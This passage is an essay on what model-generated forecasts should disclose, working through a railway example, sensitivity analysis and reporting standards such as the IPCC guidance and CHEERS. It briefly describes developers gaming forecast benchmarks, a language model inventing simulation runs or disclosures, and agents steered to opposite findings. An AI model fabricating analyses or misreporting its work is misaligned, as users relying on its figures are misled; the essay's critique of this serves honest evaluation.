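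Evaluators can make a test harder to prepare for by changing the questions. Paleka and colleagues suggest picking consistency tests at random, or using a second model to search for questions on which the first is likely to give inconsistent answers. Questions about future events are even harder to prepare for, because nobody knows the answers yet. But according to the *Pitfalls* study, developers can still game these questions when many outcomes depend on one event. Before a close election, a developer could enter two versions of a model, each giving a different candidate a 100% chance of winning and basing all its other forecasts on that result. One version will probably score very well, and the developer can advertise that one.

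## What a model-generated forecast should disclose

Most people who read a forecast won't test it, so they rely heavily on the information that comes with it. The table lists six things that a language model, or whoever passes its forecast on, could disclose.

| Requirement | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|
| Label every input as measured, cited, inferred or guessed | Guesses that look like data |
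| Show priors and likelihood ratios | Percentages that hide the judgments behind them |
| Give a sensitivity analysis | One result standing in for many possible ones |
| Supply code and logs, or say that no simulation was run | Invented runs and results from the wrong run |
| Round to what the tests support | Digits that reflect only noise |
| Report the record on similar resolved questions | Ranges that are too narrow and probabilities that are too extreme |

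An input labeled "measured" should come from data the user supplied or the model collected, and one labeled "cited" from a source the reader can open. An "inferred" input follows from other inputs, while a "guessed" one rests only on a general impression. A model could pass off a guess that buying land will take 14 months as "inferred from typical projects", so it should give its reasoning for each inference. If a company took 20 months to buy the land for a 40-kilometer line, then 14 months for a 28-kilometer line is an inference, and a reader can redo it or object to it.

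A label also has to stay attached to its number. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe a program that subtracted a reconstruction of past climate from a climate model's projection of the future and reported the difference as climate change. Part of the difference came from the climate model's usual error. Neither data set was faulty, so the researchers want each one to carry a machine-readable label stating what it is and what users may compare it with. The inputs to a forecast could carry similar labels. If a second language model received "land purchase: 14 months, guessed", the label could at least prompt it to look for a better figure.

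A forecast should include the model's record on similar questions, such as "26 of this model's 40 earlier cost ranges for railways contained the final cost". Usually nobody has kept such a record, in which case a short note like "no record on railways" is enough.

### How to do a sensitivity analysis

The simplest method is to change one input at a time, returning each to its starting value before changing the next. The table shows the results for the railway, using ranges that are themselves guesses. The starting point is 63.3%, which follows from average times of 14 months for land purchase and 30.6 months for building and testing.

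| Input | Range tried | Chance of opening within 48 months |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for land purchase | 8 to 24 months | 83% to 25% |
| Average time for building and testing | 26 to 38 months | 79% to 34% |
| Standard deviation for land purchase | 3 to 12 months | 65% to 59% |
| Standard deviation for building and testing | 4 to 14 months | 68% to 59% |

The averages clearly matter more than the standard deviations, so somebody with an afternoon to spend on research should spend it on the averages.

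But several inputs can be wrong together. The chance is 8% if both averages are at the slow end of their ranges and 92% if both are at the fast end. Those extremes are unlikely if the two errors are unrelated, so an analyst would usually draw all the uncertain inputs at random instead. Suppose the error in the guessed average has a standard deviation of 4 months for land purchase and 3 months for building. The error in the sum of the two averages then has a standard deviation of 5 months, and the middle 80% of draws give chances between 38% and 84%.

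Changing one input at a time can also miss interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Suppose the line can open only when both the track and the trains are ready, and each is due after 50 months. Having just one of them ready after 40 months wouldn't open the line sooner, because the other would still take 50. An analyst who tested each change separately would conclude that neither matters, although making both would open the line ten months earlier.

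The problem gets worse as inputs are added. If each input is rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with its starting value at 0, the possible combinations of two inputs fill a square. The one-at-a-time runs all lie within the largest circle that fits inside the square, which covers 79% of its area. With ten inputs, the equivalent ball fills only 0.25% of the ten-dimensional cube. Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in sensitivity analysis, has used this geometry to argue against relying on one-at-a-time runs.

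Variance-based measures deal with interactions by asking how much of the variation in a result comes from each input. If Y is the result and X is one input, the first-order index is

Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

where E[Y | X] is the average result for a given value of X. It is the share of the variance that an analyst could expect to remove by learning X. The total index also counts X's interactions with other inputs. It is the share that would remain, on average, if the analyst learned everything except X.

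Suppose the track and the trains each have an even chance of taking 40 or 50 months, independently. The line then has a one-quarter chance of opening after 40 months and otherwise opens after 50, which gives a variance of 18.75. The line takes 50 months if the track does, and 45 on average if the track takes 40. The variance of those two averages is 6.25, so the first-order index for the track is one third. The trains have the same index. The interaction between the two accounts for the remaining third of the variance, so each has a total index of two thirds.

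The times for the railway's two stages add up, so there is no interaction between them. Land purchase accounts for 36% of the variance in the simulated opening time (6² out of 10²), but 64% of the doubt about the *average* opening time (4² out of 5²), if the guessed errors of 4 and 3 months are right. An analyst who reports only the 36% leaves out the more useful figure, because the user can reduce the doubt about the average by looking up earlier land purchases but can't do much about ordinary variation from one project to the next.

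A threshold is often easier to use than any of these measures. With the other inputs unchanged, the railway's chance of opening in time falls below 50% if land purchase takes more than 17.4 months on average. For an 80% chance, it can take no more than 9 months. Someone who has bought land for a railway can judge whether those times are realistic without knowing what a variance is.

None of this covers structural uncertainty unless the analyst also varies the model's structure, for example by letting building start before the company owns all the land. People can also choose ranges to suit a conclusion, because narrow ranges can make a forecast look solid and absurdly wide ones can make it look worthless. Saltelli and several colleagues therefore proposed "sensitivity auditing" in 2013, which also examines who built a model, what they wanted from it, and whether it addresses the right problem.

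### What existing standards require

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets a rule against unsupported precision for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. If nobody understands what determines a quantity, authors should describe the evidence and explain the main factors. If they know only whether it will rise or fall, they should say which. With better evidence they can give an order of magnitude, then a range, then a probability, then a full distribution. They should have high or very high confidence in any probability or distribution they give.

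The railway forecast gave a probability based on a paragraph or two from the user. Under the IPCC rule, it would probably have given only a range. The guidance also tells authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. Likewise, a chatbot shouldn't answer 50% when it lacks the evidence to estimate a probability.

Authors must also provide a "traceable account" of the evidence behind each main finding and estimate the role of structural uncertainty, which experts tend to underestimate. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* cites criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the distinctions between its three scales remain unclear.

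Under *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, US intelligence analysts should separate what their sources report from what they themselves assume. They should state any assumption that an argument depends on and explain what would follow if it were wrong. They should also identify signs that would change their judgment. In a forecast of a railway's opening date, that could mean writing "if the company doesn't own half the land within a year, expect a late opening". Analysts should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong.

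American intelligence analysts and the IPCC both assign probability ranges to words, but their ranges differ. A 63% chance is "likely" on the analysts' scale (55 to 80%) but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's (33 to 66%). A forecaster who uses either term should give the number beside it.

*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), written for British civil servants, comes closest to requiring labeled inputs. Analysts log each assumption with its effect, its reliability, the reason for it, and the names of the people who made it and signed it off. Someone other than the analyst must check the work. The latest edition adds advice on "black box" models, including AI, whose workings are hard to inspect. For these, it puts more weight on the design of the analysis and on expert checks of the outputs.

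Health economists estimate whether treatments are worth their cost, often using simulations that combine trial results with assumptions about the distant future. *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement* (Husereau, Drummond and colleagues, 2022) provides a 28-item checklist for their reports. They should report every input with its value, range and reference, any assumed distributions, and how uncertainty about inputs, judgments and projections affects the results. They should also say whether the model is public and where to find it.

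*ELEVATE-GenAI* (Fleurence, Dawoud and colleagues, 2025) is a separate reporting list for health-economic studies in which a language model does a substantial part of the work. Under it, researchers should report the model's version, the date they used it, the prompts and the settings. They should also report whether they assessed uncertainty, how they measured it, and whether the model's confidence seemed well calibrated for the task. This uncertainty item comes closer than anything else in these standards to requiring a forecaster's record. But Fleurence and colleagues rate the maturity of the available methods for it as "low", so researchers will find little agreement on how to comply.

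*Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* (Kruschke, 2021) responds to surveys showing that published Bayesian analyses often leave out important information. The guidelines cover the prior, the computation, the posterior and how far the conclusion depends on the choice of prior. Reporting that dependence would have shown that the railway's ranking of causes reverses after a small change in the guessed ratios.

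The companies that build language models also have rules, but theirs are more general. OpenAI, whose Model Spec describes how it wants its models to behave, wrote in 2025 that it prefers an admission of uncertainty to confident information that may be wrong. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, asks its model Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning. A made-up simulation would go against both companies' guidance, but a model could satisfy a loose reading of either by adding "this is uncertain" after a figure such as 63.3%.

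Legal duties so far apply to particular institutions. According to the National Intelligence University, a US government college, a flawed 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons included unexplained statements of confidence. That assessment and the September 11 attacks led Congress to pass a 2004 law requiring regular evaluation of whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty. Fleurence and colleagues also list draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on AI in regulatory submissions, and position statements from the bodies that assess treatments in Britain and Canada. None of these rules covers a chatbot that answers a question about a railway from a member of the public.

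### The railway forecast, rewritten

A version that follows the six requirements could be quite short:

> The line has about a 60% chance of opening within 48 months. I had no data on this project, so I guessed the main inputs: 14 months to buy the land, then about 31 to build and test the line. Other reasonable guesses for those two times mostly give a chance between about 40% and 85%. Land purchase is the biggest unknown. If it usually takes more than about 17 months, the line will probably open late. Finding out how long it took on nearby lines would improve this forecast more than any further calculation. The cost might be around $5 billion, and my 80% range of $4 to $6 billion is also a guess. Four news reports mention landowners refusing to sell, but they may share a source, so I haven't given percentages for the causes of delay. The attached program assumes that building can't start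 until the company owns all the land. If it can start halfway through land purchase, the chance of opening within 48 months is nearer 90%. I have no record of forecasts for similar lines.

The new version gives no odds for land purchase versus tunnelling, so it has no priors or likelihood ratios to disclose. The alternative was to keep the 90.6% and list the prior and all four ratios, but dropping a number that nobody can defend is simpler than documenting it.

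The 10,000 simulated schedules are also gone, because the exact formula takes only a few lines of code and is easier for a reader to check.

### Objections

A casual question, such as whether to take an umbrella, calls for little disclosure. The AQuA Book makes checks proportionate to the risk and complexity of an analysis, and Fleurence and colleagues exempt minor uses such as editing text. Disclosure should also increase with precision. "Probably, but I'm guessing" already discloses most of what a casual question needs, but a forecast of 63.3% should come with an explanation of the decimal place. A model can keep further details ready and offer them, since it can't always tell what is at stake. Someone who seems to be asking idly about a railway may be about to buy a house beside the station.

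Preparing the details now takes little time. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Tools for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis (CEA) Model Input Curation*, Ganna, Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to find five inputs for a model of treatments for depression. Each chatbot finished within ten minutes and scored 9 or 10 points out of 12. They found reasonable values and lost points mainly for incomplete reporting of uncertainty and unclear citations, so a reader would lack some of the information needed to judge those values. This was a small test in a well-studied field, and good figures for railway land may be harder to find.

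Another objection is that readers will skip the disclosure, or misread it. Even researchers misuse reporting standards. Husereau and colleagues cite a study of 50 articles that mentioned the original CHEERS checklist, of which only 42% used it appropriately. A common mistake was to treat it as a measure of a study's quality, when it covers only how well the authors reported the study. (The study gives a 95% confidence interval of 28 to 56%. That allows only for sampling error, but the articles were a convenience sample, so the true share could easily lie outside it.)

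A disclosure could therefore make a bad forecast more persuasive, as adding a range did for bad advice in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments. Developers could test this by giving people the original railway forecast, the rewritten one, or just "about 60%", and letting them bet on a set of projects with known outcomes. Until somebody does, the safest course is to put the most important disclosure where readers are most likely to see it. Readers of the rewritten forecast learn within two sentences that the inputs were guesses.

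The most serious objection to these disclosures is that a model can invent them too. It can write "I varied land purchase from 8 to 24 months" without having varied anything, or label a guess as cited. A reader could catch the first by checking the code and logs, and the second by opening the source. But if the model does run the analysis with ranges it made up, the logs won't show that the ranges are too narrow.

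Thresholds help here because they don't depend on a range. The 17.4-month tipping point can be calculated without estimating how long land purchase might take. It still depends on the guesses about building and on the structure of the program, but the reader can ask someone who knows whether land purchase is likely to take longer than that.

The IPCC's guidance suggests that authors write down their own assessments before discussing them, because groups of experts tend to converge on one view and stay too close to earlier estimates. The railway's user could check the range in a similar way by opening a new conversation and asking how long land purchase takes, without mentioning 14 months. If the answer is "one to four years", the range of 8 to 24 months was too narrow. An answer close to 14 months would be less informative, since it comes from the same model.

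A disclosure can describe one analysis honestly and completely and still mislead, if someone chose that analysis for its result. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two AI agents the same American health survey. They told one to find a link between higher vitamin D levels and fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find none. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded. The first found that symptom scores fell by 0.045 points for every 10 units of vitamin D, with a p-value of 0.0006. The second found a change of +0.0005 points per unit, with a p-value of 0.855.

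The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the same units, the second agent's 95% interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060 points, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045. But two readers who each saw only one of the papers would form very different impressions, and neither would find a fault in the code. Neither would know how many other analyses the agent tried, or could have tried, or what results those analyses gave.

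Fa and Culjak propose having agents attack their own results. They argue that researchers used to skip such checks because they took too long, and that this excuse no longer holds once an agent can run a check as easily as it ran the analysis. For the railway, the user could ask a second model for the most reasonable version of the program in which the line opens late, and publish both versions.

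### Who should carry the duty

Developers are in the best position to disclose where a number came from. A chatbot's software already records whether a program ran and what it returned, so it could mark those figures automatically. Users can't reconstruct this afterwards, even by asking the model, because its answer is also generated text. A developer would also need to build the feature only once for all users.

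But a developer doesn't know what the forecast is for or whether the user has better data. It also can't stop someone from copying 63.3% into a slide without its label.

Institutions that publish forecasts have mostly taken the duty on themselves. Under the AQuA Book, a British government department remains accountable for the quality of analysis it commissions from outside. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), an IPCC workshop briefing that the panel has not endorsed, reports similar rules for two international assessments. Authors working on the IPCC's report on cities are fully responsible for their text and may not use AI to write it or draw its conclusions. The UN Environment Programme required contributors to its latest global assessment to get approval before using generative AI and to disclose the use publicly.

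The briefing also states that AI "cannot assign confidence or likelihood ratings" because these require human judgment. This is too strong as a claim about ability, since recent models have given 80% ranges that contained the correct answer about 80% of the time on at least one kind of question. It makes more sense as a rule about responsibility, because a government can question the scientist who signed a rating that turns out to be badly wrong.

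Publishers, unlike readers, can also make disclosure a condition of publication. Fa and Culjak suggest that journals require a runnable version of each analysis and encourage reviewers to have an agent check it. A newspaper or consultancy could do the same with forecasts and reject any figure submitted without its inputs.

People who ask a chatbot for a forecast for their own use can't reasonably be expected to write an assumptions log, and if they misjudge the forecast, they mostly harm themselves. They take on more responsibility when they pass the number on. A council officer who puts the railway's 63.3% in a briefing has published it, and should at least write "a chatbot's estimate, based on guessed inputs" next to it.
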